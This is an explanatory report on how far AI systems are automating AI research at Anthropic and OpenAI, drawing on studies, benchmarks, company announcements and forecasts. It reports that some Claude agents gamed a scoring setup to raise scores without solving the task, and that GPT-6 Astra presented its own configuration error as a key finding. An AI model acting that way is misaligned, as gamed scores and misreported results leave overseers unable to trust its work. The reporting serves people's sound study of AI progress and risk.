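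The acceleration surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### OpenAI's loss curve

No outside group has published a comparable study of OpenAI, but in November 2026 the company released data that show how quickly one part of its work is improving. A language model is first trained to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts, so a lower loss means a better model. Researchers often state this loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model predicts the next piece of text about as well as a random guess among four equally likely options.

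OpenAI published the logarithm of this number for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. It tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, seven months bring as much improvement as the previous four years did.

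The sevenfold change does not mean that OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool. But he explains that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve problems. A company that spent several years improving that stage would show little progress in pretraining loss, however much better its products became.

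That may be what happened at OpenAI. In gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong argues that the company failed for two years to scale up its pretraining and then solved the problem. The break in the trend coincides with a model called Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the break came when OpenAI's researchers applied two years of accumulated, ordinary human work, with far more computing power than their last successful run had used. The writer does not claim to know that this is true, but considers it the explanation to rule out first.

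This is a good objection, because a slow period makes whatever follows look fast. If OpenAI had made the same total progress at an even rate from the start of 2022 to late 2026, the figure would have fallen by roughly 0.045 a year, with no break. If the rapid fall continues through 2027, after the backlog has run out, the objection will be much weaker.

Broader measures of what models can do don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site, describes a possible explanation from a METR note of 5 December. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, and that the capability indices reflect this while pretraining loss does not. METR says the note had less review than its usual research.

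The curve measures the pace of improvement but not its cause, so it would look the same if people had done all the work at that pace.

### More code, but not many more releases

Outside the AI companies, a large rise in code has so far produced a much smaller rise in finished software. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described the study that September in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

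If the two percentages described the same programmers, 2.8 times the activity would have produced 1.3 times the releases. That would make β in Kwa's formula about a quarter rather than a half, and Anthropic's eightfold rise would then give an uplift of 1.7. The comparison is rough, because 180% is the top of a range and because releases vary in size, so a team can get more done without releasing more often.

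According to Anthropic's report, programmers saved about a billion sets of changes (commits) on GitHub in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were on course for 14 billion a year. The amount of useful software is very unlikely to have grown 14-fold, so activity can grow much faster than useful output.

Anthropic's researchers may turn code into results more efficiently than most programmers do. An experiment only has to run correctly and answer a question that somebody at the company is asking, whereas a new app has to find users, which is hard when many similar apps already exist. But someone still has to choose which experiments are worth the computing time, and an agent that runs ten times as many adds little if most of them are not.

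## How much of the research, beyond the code, can AI do?

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its training data began with easy examples. Testing this requires code that sorts the examples by difficulty, trains one model on the sorted data and another on shuffled data, and compares the two. An agent can now write and run all of that code. But the researcher has to decide beforehand whether this idea deserves the computing time more than fifty others do, and afterwards whether a small difference between the two models means anything.

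Anthropic drew the same distinction in its June report. It said that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goals. According to the report, people are still better at picking the important problems, deciding which results to trust, and knowing when to give up on an approach. Researchers call these skills research judgement or "research taste".

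### When somebody else sets the goal

Repeating a finished study takes the least judgement. The CORE-Bench benchmark gives a model a published paper's code and data, and the model has to rerun the whole analysis and get the same results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test fifteen months later.

Anthropic also gives every new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

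Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading 52 as a real-world training speed-up. The result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. A company's real training code can probably be improved much less, because its engineers have already spent years making it faster. Anthropic considers it more informative to compare the models' results with each other and with a person's.

The comparison with a person is less exact than it looks, because it uses what somebody achieves in a working day rather than the most they could achieve in a month. Claude is still clearly far faster at this kind of work. Choosing what to change next takes some judgement, but timing the result reveals a bad choice almost immediately.

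### Nine agents and a safety problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude worked on the open research problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small model as the teacher and a model eight times its size as the student. The teacher labelled which of two chat replies was better and was often wrong, and the student had to learn to judge better than its teacher.

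They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a method that recovered 23% of the gap would make the student right 64.6% of the time. Recovering 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

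Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, the best of which recovered 23%. Nine Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, which Anthropic calculated as $22 per agent-hour. The agents proposed their own ideas, designed and ran the experiments, and shared what they learned on a forum. They also succeeded with many approaches the researchers had expected to fail, so the researchers' judgement was not an especially good guide in this case.

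The comparison favored the agents. The researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents also had about seven times as many hours. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this to raise their scores without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The best one also worked for checking mathematics and code, while the other worked only for mathematics.

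People chose the problem, designed the scoring, and gave each agent a different broad direction to start from. Agents that started without directions soon settled on the same few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own answers. They improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

The result did not clearly carry over to a production model. When the researchers applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 using the company's own training systems, the model gained half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they set the method up badly, but they also observe that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

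A later project did better at full scale. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 propose fixes for safety failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, this automated research had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version the company released. People had again chosen the problem, and the agents mostly refined methods from the research literature. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of the proposals used one published technique.

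### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested how well Claude models decide what to try next within a research project. It used real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers were investigating questions such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had set off in a direction that proved to be a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It rated the model's step better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April.

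The researcher had chosen badly at every one of these moments, so the models only had to improve on a mistake. Anthropic acknowledges this, and reports in a footnote that at 127 other moments, when the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The company ran this second test to check whether the judge was biased, and the result suggests it was not, because a judge biased toward Claude's suggestions would have preferred them in both tests. But the result also means that the 64% does not show that Claude chooses better than Anthropic's researchers. If every moment in a session were like those in one of these two groups, Claude would win half the time only if the researchers were going astray at more than two-thirds of all moments. If they went astray at one moment in five, Claude would win about 29% of the time.

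This estimate may understate how good Claude's suggestions were. A suggestion as good as the researcher's would not count as better, so some of the remaining 80% may have been ties. The judge also knew how each session ended, and hindsight makes a move that worked look wiser than it was. The rise from 51% to 64% is stronger evidence, because the judge assessed all the models on the same moments and with the same hindsight. Claude's alternatives could also help a researcher who has taken a wrong turn and suspects it at the time.

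### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026) put "leads" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Dunya News (2026) used no quotation marks in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, and readers could easily have imagined that Claude was deciding what Anthropic should research.

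"Leads" is a level on a scale devised by Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance and collaboration to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that AI leads at AL4, where it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. A person still decides that the task is worth doing. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it entirely alone.

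To produce the figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude investigated how people did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude assigned the levels.

A scale with so few levels can make steady progress look sudden. If Claude was doing slightly too little of many tasks in February to count as leading them, a modest improvement could have moved all of them up at about the same time. A share of tasks also doesn't reflect how much each one matters. Deciding what the next Claude should learn could be a single entry on a list with many routine checks. The 26% is good evidence that people at Anthropic now hand over whole tasks far more often than they did in the winter, but weak evidence about who chooses the direction of the research. OpenAI's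 agents have also been taking on longer research tasks, though they still fail at many of them.

### Forty hours on one chip

Anthropic designed all of these tests of Claude except CORE-Bench, and Claude graded the last two. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), an October paper from P-Zero Research, compared models with outside experts and scored them on results.

TasteVal has eight research tasks, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The model then decides what to try next. This setup prevents a model with poor judgement from scoring well just because it is good at programming. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task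 as the standard. The experts and the models each had 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI.

The main score measures how much less computing a model needs to match the expert. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. The uncertainty is large because there were only eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, which corresponds to a range of 35 to 9 hours. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

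Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Efficiency can rise faster than quality because the last few points of a score take the longest to gain. If an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and needs 20 more for the rest, a model that scores about 5% higher throughout will reach the expert's final score in half the time. The three-month doubling is therefore a poor guide to how much better the research is getting.

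Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had a model classify 540 of the models' submitted solutions, and it identified no component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either. Forty hours is a short time to invent something, so this part of the test cannot show whether the models or the experts are more original.

The experts were better at deciding which results to trust. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point will usually score slightly differently, so a small improvement may be luck. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller gain. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

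The tasks are also tidier than real research, because the model gets a quick and reliable score for everything it tries. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance. The experts always had the scoring method, so the lower figure probably understates how the model would compare with them if neither had it. If Opus 5.5's efficiency also fell by half, it would be roughly level with the experts instead of more than twice as efficient.

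TasteVal shows that the best models, when given a clear problem and a way to measure success, can now plan a series of experiments at least as efficiently as good researchers. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, it does not test how well models choose problems.

### Epoch AI tries to replace its own staff

Epoch AI tested models on the work its employees do, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts. In its October test, it gave six models 11 tasks and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

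In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper explains that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it missed may be the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

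In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could write, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The conclusion was wrong even though the code had run, and a busy supervisor might well have believed it.

In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports average scores of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82% for Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

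They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a concern for Anthropic's 26% figure, which depends entirely on Claude's assessments of Claude. The same bias may not apply, because Claude was assessing how staff did a task rather than which of two answers was better, but a sample graded by people would show whether it does.

Epoch's tasks resemble an ordinary job more closely than TasteVal's do, and the models did less well on them. Both tests showed the same weakness in judging results, though. Fable 5.1 trusted small gains it had not checked, and GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery. Anthropic lists deciding which results to trust among the things people still do better, and both outside tests support this.

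Epoch's bar is also high and a poor measure of usefulness, because an employee who has to correct a fifth of an AI draft may still save most of a day. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Picking the question

The choice of problem is the hardest part of judgement to test, because nobody knows how the problems not chosen would have turned out. Researchers have therefore mostly compared models' choices with those of experts.

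In August, Anthropic tested whether Claude Fable 5 could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using pairs where experienced researchers agreed on which was better. It picked the better one 60% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and human experts got about 77%. There were only 92 comparisons, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. Political science is very different from training language models, but the pattern fits what Anthropic says about Claude, which is that it is strong once the question is fixed and weaker at choosing the question.

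Some of the evidence doesn't fit that pattern. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but did far worse on the concrete approaches. Epoch's models had the same trouble. This may be because the literature is full of promising directions, so naming one is easy, while finding a better question than an expert's, or a workable first experiment, requires knowing what is likely to succeed. IdeaTaste also scores proposals on agreement with other researchers, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else pursued would score badly.

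### Does judgement matter most?

If choosing the problem matters most, an AI that does everything else is a capable assistant but cannot drive progress by itself. Anthropic raises this objection to its own evidence and admits that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce the judgement to choose problems well. It replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insight, and that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. "In between, most progress is incremental," it says. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says Claude is good at this work.

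Wen and colleagues go further and suggest that research may need diversity more than taste, since a team of agents can try many approaches and keep whichever scores best. In their project, some less elegant ideas beat more elegant ones.

This works when experiments are cheap. Each training run in their project took less than two hours. A full-scale run costs far too much for a company to try fifty and keep the best, so it has to test ideas on small models and guess which will still work on a large one. The method that gained only half a point on Sonnet 4 shows how such a guess can fail. Incremental research constantly involves such choices. Jaffe and Sherburn define doubling a researcher's judgement as worth the same as doubling the computing power available for experiments, which makes judgement most valuable where chips are scarce.

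Anthropic's other, stronger reply is that people can direct far more work than before, even if Claude never acquires good judgement. If choosing the direction takes five hours of a 100-hour project and agents do the other 95, one person could direct twenty projects in the time that one used to take. The real gain would be much smaller, because the twentieth idea would probably be worse than the first and the company would need chips for all twenty projects. But research could still speed up a great deal while people made all the important choices, which is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

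Judgement may also be trainable. Anthropic notes that models have acquired skills they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny, but it allows that more computing power and data might never produce the judgement that separates a competent researcher from a great one. In March, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reported in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* that eleven leading models were barely better than chance at ranking research pitches in management. Language models could make such judgements after further training on journals' publication decisions. A model trained this way learns what editors accept, which is not always what proves right. To use the same method, AI companies would need a similar record of their own past choices and how they turned out.

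Jaffe and Sherburn measured a related skill by asking models to predict an experiment's score before anybody ran it. A researcher who could do this well would waste little computing time on experiments that were bound to fail. The models have closed about half the gap between naively guessing that the score will be the same as last time and making the best prediction that random variation allows. The trend has been steady since GPT-4 Turbo, and if it continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030.

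## What did Pachocki say about 2028, and how far has OpenAI come?

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman and Pachocki said OpenAI was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman repeated both dates on X but warned, "We may totally fail at this goal", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He said OpenAI was announcing the goal anyway because the effects could be so large that the public ought to know.

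Neither man put a probability on meeting either date. The goal still matters because it guides spending. Altman said the systems would run on hundreds of thousands of chips, and OpenAI was planning about 30 gigawatts of computing power at a total cost of around $1.4 trillion.

Altman preferred this goal to the vaguer one of artificial general intelligence (AGI). TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as wanting to build an automated researcher and "define what that means" rather than satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. This left OpenAI to set the definition that it would have to meet.

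The first version was fairly demanding. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Pachocki said the intern should handle packages of work from start to finish and reliably propose follow-up experiments. The researcher would form hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results with limited supervision.

### The difference between an intern and a researcher

Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, from the MIT Technology Review interview, that by March 2026 the automated researcher had become OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years. The intern was now a system for tasks that would take a person a few days. The 2028 version would be a group of agents that could keep working indefinitely and as coherently as people do.

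In the April podcast, the host asked Pachocki how he would know that OpenAI had reached the first milestone. According to The Transcript Desk's transcript, he distinguished an intern from a researcher by how long the system can work on its own and how specific its instructions have to be. An intern might be told to train a model on sorted data and check whether it learns faster, while a researcher might be told only to make the company's models learn faster and report back in six months.

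These two requirements are closely connected. Pachocki pointed out that even when a year-long problem has a clear test at the end, what to do on the first day is very open-ended. An agent fixing a failing test finds out every few minutes whether its fix worked, but three weeks into a year-long project it has no such test and must judge its own progress.

Pachocki thought models still had to get better at this. Other gaps were more practical, such as connecting models to the files, background knowledge and computer systems that a researcher uses. OpenAI's internal models had produced a few small ideas that proved useful, but he hoped for better ones and expected far more.

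Pachocki thought OpenAI already had the pieces for the intern and mostly needed to put them together. His first reason for believing the company was on schedule was that it now used Codex for most of its coding. That is good evidence that the intern is on schedule, because its work is mostly code once somebody has specified the task. It is weaker evidence for the researcher, because agents could write all of OpenAI's code even if nobody trusted them with a vague instruction.

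His second reason was mathematics. In about an hour, he had seen a model come up with ideas he would have been proud to have in a week or two. But he said progress is much easier to recognise in mathematics than in programming, and AI research seldom has anything as definite as a proof to check.

### OpenAI says it has its intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal, which was due that month. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At the same time, Pachocki published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

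OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result, and it had an obvious interest in succeeding. The definition also sets no minimum success rate, so a system that "can carry out" a three-day task might succeed nine times in ten or once in ten. The text of the announcement gives no success rate for tasks of that length. For tasks of four to eight hours, it states that people had to step in on more than half of the successful ones.

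The new definition also no longer mentions proposing follow-up experiments, which was a requirement in October 2025. OpenAI had already dropped it by March, when Heaven reported the "few days" version. A system that needs help can still count as an intern, since human interns also get well-defined tasks and need help with them.

The company disclosed some limits that a purely promotional account would have left out. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The intern claim is believable on these terms, largely because the definition is so easy to meet. In Epoch AI's tests that autumn, OpenAI's models likewise did useful parts of a research job but never met the standard for an employee. However, no outsider has checked the claim from within OpenAI, the way METR checked the pace of progress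 at Anthropic.

### What an agent-workday measures

According to the announcement, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, a figure that made headlines. Before June, its agents had run for fewer hours in total than its people worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 hours of running time for each person's eight-hour day, spread over agents that work in parallel. This is less than it sounds, because a single agent that never stopped would have a higher ratio of 4.2. It would run for 168 hours a week, or 21 agent-workdays, against a person's five workdays.

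The figure measures effort, like the hours people spend in an office. If a researcher has three agents work on the same bug for eight hours each and one finds it, that counts as three agent-workdays. The count would be the same if all three had failed. If a better model then finds a similar bug in one hour with one agent, the count falls to an eighth of an agent-workday, even though the researcher is better off.

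The spending figures have the same weakness. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The Rundown AI, a technology newsletter, points out that these figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, not on its own costs. It adds that the "researchers" include people in support roles.

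Spending at least shows how much computing OpenAI is willing to divert from other work to its agents. The Information quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen as predicting that researchers would soon spend as much on Codex as the company spends on hiring researchers. Managers probably wouldn't accept that expense if they thought the agents achieved little, though they could be wrong about that.

The most persuasive evidence in the September report is that researchers asked other people for help less often. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Fewer people also asked for help in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI did not find that they had moved to another channel run by people. Running more agents could not by itself have caused this decline. The agents must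 have been solving many of the problems, or at least enough that researchers asked them first.

Among researchers who ran experiments, the average number per person also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that it had much more computing power by then, so it cannot credit the whole rise to Codex.

### Nearly half, without help

In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which came closer to measuring results by estimating how often agents finished a research task without anybody stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

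| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If agents always finished 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 26% to 72% would lift the success rate from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. Such a large shift seems unlikely. In September, OpenAI had described researchers handing over higher-level and longer tasks, which would lower the success rate if the tasks also became harder within each time band. Better agents probably account for much of the rise, but nobody can say how much from these numbers.

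The table also allows a rough estimate of how the intern would do on tasks lasting a few days. In October, the success rate fell by about a quarter when task length doubled. If it kept falling at that rate, agents would finish about 20% of three-day tasks unaided, compared with about 4% by the same calculation for March. An intern with a 20% success rate on such tasks still fits OpenAI's definition, but many readers of the September announcement would have expected a more capable one.

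The agents were also running more. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), daily running time averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, about four times the August figure, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. OpenAI said that more expensive models and changes in how the agents behave may explain part of the recent growth.

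The same report includes a survey of 101 people that better measures how useful the agents are. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier agents. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

By Greenblatt's formula for labour and computing power, a 40% cut in labour would slow research by 24%, and a 30% cut in computing power would slow it by 15%. If the agents are worth that much, they speed up research by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3. METR's figures for Anthropic imply about 1.7. The two estimates are hard to compare, because the survey question was hypothetical and people may be unwilling to trade away their colleagues. But if OpenAI's researchers believed agents had doubled the pace of their work, they should have been willing to give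 up much more.

The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped to produce key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests progress towards the better ideas that Pachocki wanted in April, although "helped" doesn't show how much of the thinking Codex did. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

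### How an agent can write all the code and still need help

The success rate varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The rate was 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

OpenAI's 25% counts only coding tasks that agents finished without anybody stepping in. The other 75% include tasks that succeeded after a person helped, so the figure conflicts less than it seems to with OpenAI's researchers no longer writing code. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, makes the conflict look worse, because the article's summary describes the whole 75% as failures.

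Suppose an engineer gives an agent 20 pieces of serving code to write. The agent finishes five alone. It gets another twelve wrong at first, then rewrites them after the engineer explains each mistake in a sentence or two. The engineer abandons the last three. The agent's success rate without help is 25%, but it has written every line that the company merges, so the engineer can truthfully say "I don't write code anymore". Roon, who wrote those words in January, may also have been working on a different kind of code.

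The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor guide to how close OpenAI is to an automated researcher, which has to work without most of these corrections.

Code for serving models is probably difficult because its faults are hard to see. A change can give the right answers in a test but use chips inefficiently, or fail only when thousands of people use the model at once. Monitoring often has clearer signals, such as a crashed training run or a sudden jump in loss. Monitoring may also be easier to count as a success when nothing goes wrong.

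### Forecasters who expect it sooner

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes forecasts of similar milestones. One is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

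The group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), explains a simple way to estimate the date. It takes the uplift for coding alone and assumes that the part above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate:

months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed at 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date of May 2028. If the present uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated, and the doubling time is three and a half months, the same formula gives nine months. The forecast depends heavily on people's estimates of their own speed-up, which METR's 2025 trial showed can be badly wrong.

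A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is closer to OpenAI's goal. The group defines it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

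Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Its figures imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which the group put five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, they had judged that events were moving at only 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

This is a large revision to base mainly on one heavily redacted report. Even if METR's guess of 80% for AI's share is right, its range for Anthropic's pace is consistent with AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 to 2.1. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledged that there might be modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

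Others also expect automation soon. Mowshowitz wrote in November that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he listed several ways it could fail to happen. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic and is not an independent forecaster, but he did give a probability, which OpenAI has not done for its target.

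OpenAI's date has gone from ambitious to almost cautious. When Altman warned of total failure, 2028 would have been early even for automating the coding, by Kokotajlo's later standards. A year later, the AI Futures Project expected a system that could replace the best human researchers to arrive before OpenAI's deadline for a system that works under human supervision.

The forecast date depends largely on which trend a forecaster extends. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where models have improved fastest. Jaffe and Sherburn's trend is for predicting the results of experiments, which is closer to research judgement, and it gives a date of October 2030. The later date is the better guide if a company lacks the chips to make up for poor predictions by running more experiments.

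### Seventeen months to go

In October 2026, OpenAI had 17 months left until March 2028. Its agents now finish about 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. If the length of task they can complete doubles every four months, the industry's recent pace, then by March 2028 they will finish the same share of tasks that take a person seven working days.

OpenAI's numbers from March to October suggest that the length of tasks its agents can handle doubles faster, in a little under three months, if success keeps falling with task length as it did in October. That would bring the agents to tasks of about five weeks, though they would still fail or need help more than half the time. Both calculations are crude, since they extend data on tasks of a few hours to tasks of weeks and ignore changes in what researchers delegate. But a large research project can take many months, so progress would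 have to speed up further, or OpenAI would have to count smaller projects or allow frequent help.

The agents would also have to cope with vaguer instructions. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of their output, perhaps because they are bad at it, or perhaps only because researchers prefer to do it themselves. OpenAI could find out by giving agents a broad goal and a fixed amount of computing power, then comparing their results with a human team's. By Pachocki's criterion, this would test a researcher more directly than measuring the success rate on tasks that people have already specified.

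Weak areas such as serving code will matter more as the others improve. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, in line with Amdahl's law.

OpenAI might also choose to slow down. In the summer of 2026, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it improved its safeguards. It says it will slow or stop again if it finds the risk unacceptable. If it misses March 2028 for that reason, the delay will be weak evidence about what its models could have done.

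## What dangers do the companies see in AI that builds AI, and who disagrees?

VandeHei and Allen meant the coding figures as a warning. A company that lets AI do its coding, and later its research, may eventually let it decide what the next AI should be like. They explained the danger with a single quotation from an Anthropic co-founder about "the ultimate risk".

The co-founder was Jared Kaplan, speaking to the Guardian. Landymore reports in *Risky Business*, an article on the technology site Futurism, that Kaplan predicts humanity will have to decide by 2030, or as soon as 2027, whether to let AI models train themselves. Allowing this could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build more capable ones. Axios reported the dates and the phrase accurately.

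There might never be a single moment when somebody decides to let AI improve itself. Anthropic's engineers gave up typing code gradually, and researchers could give up making decisions the same way.

### What counts as self-improvement

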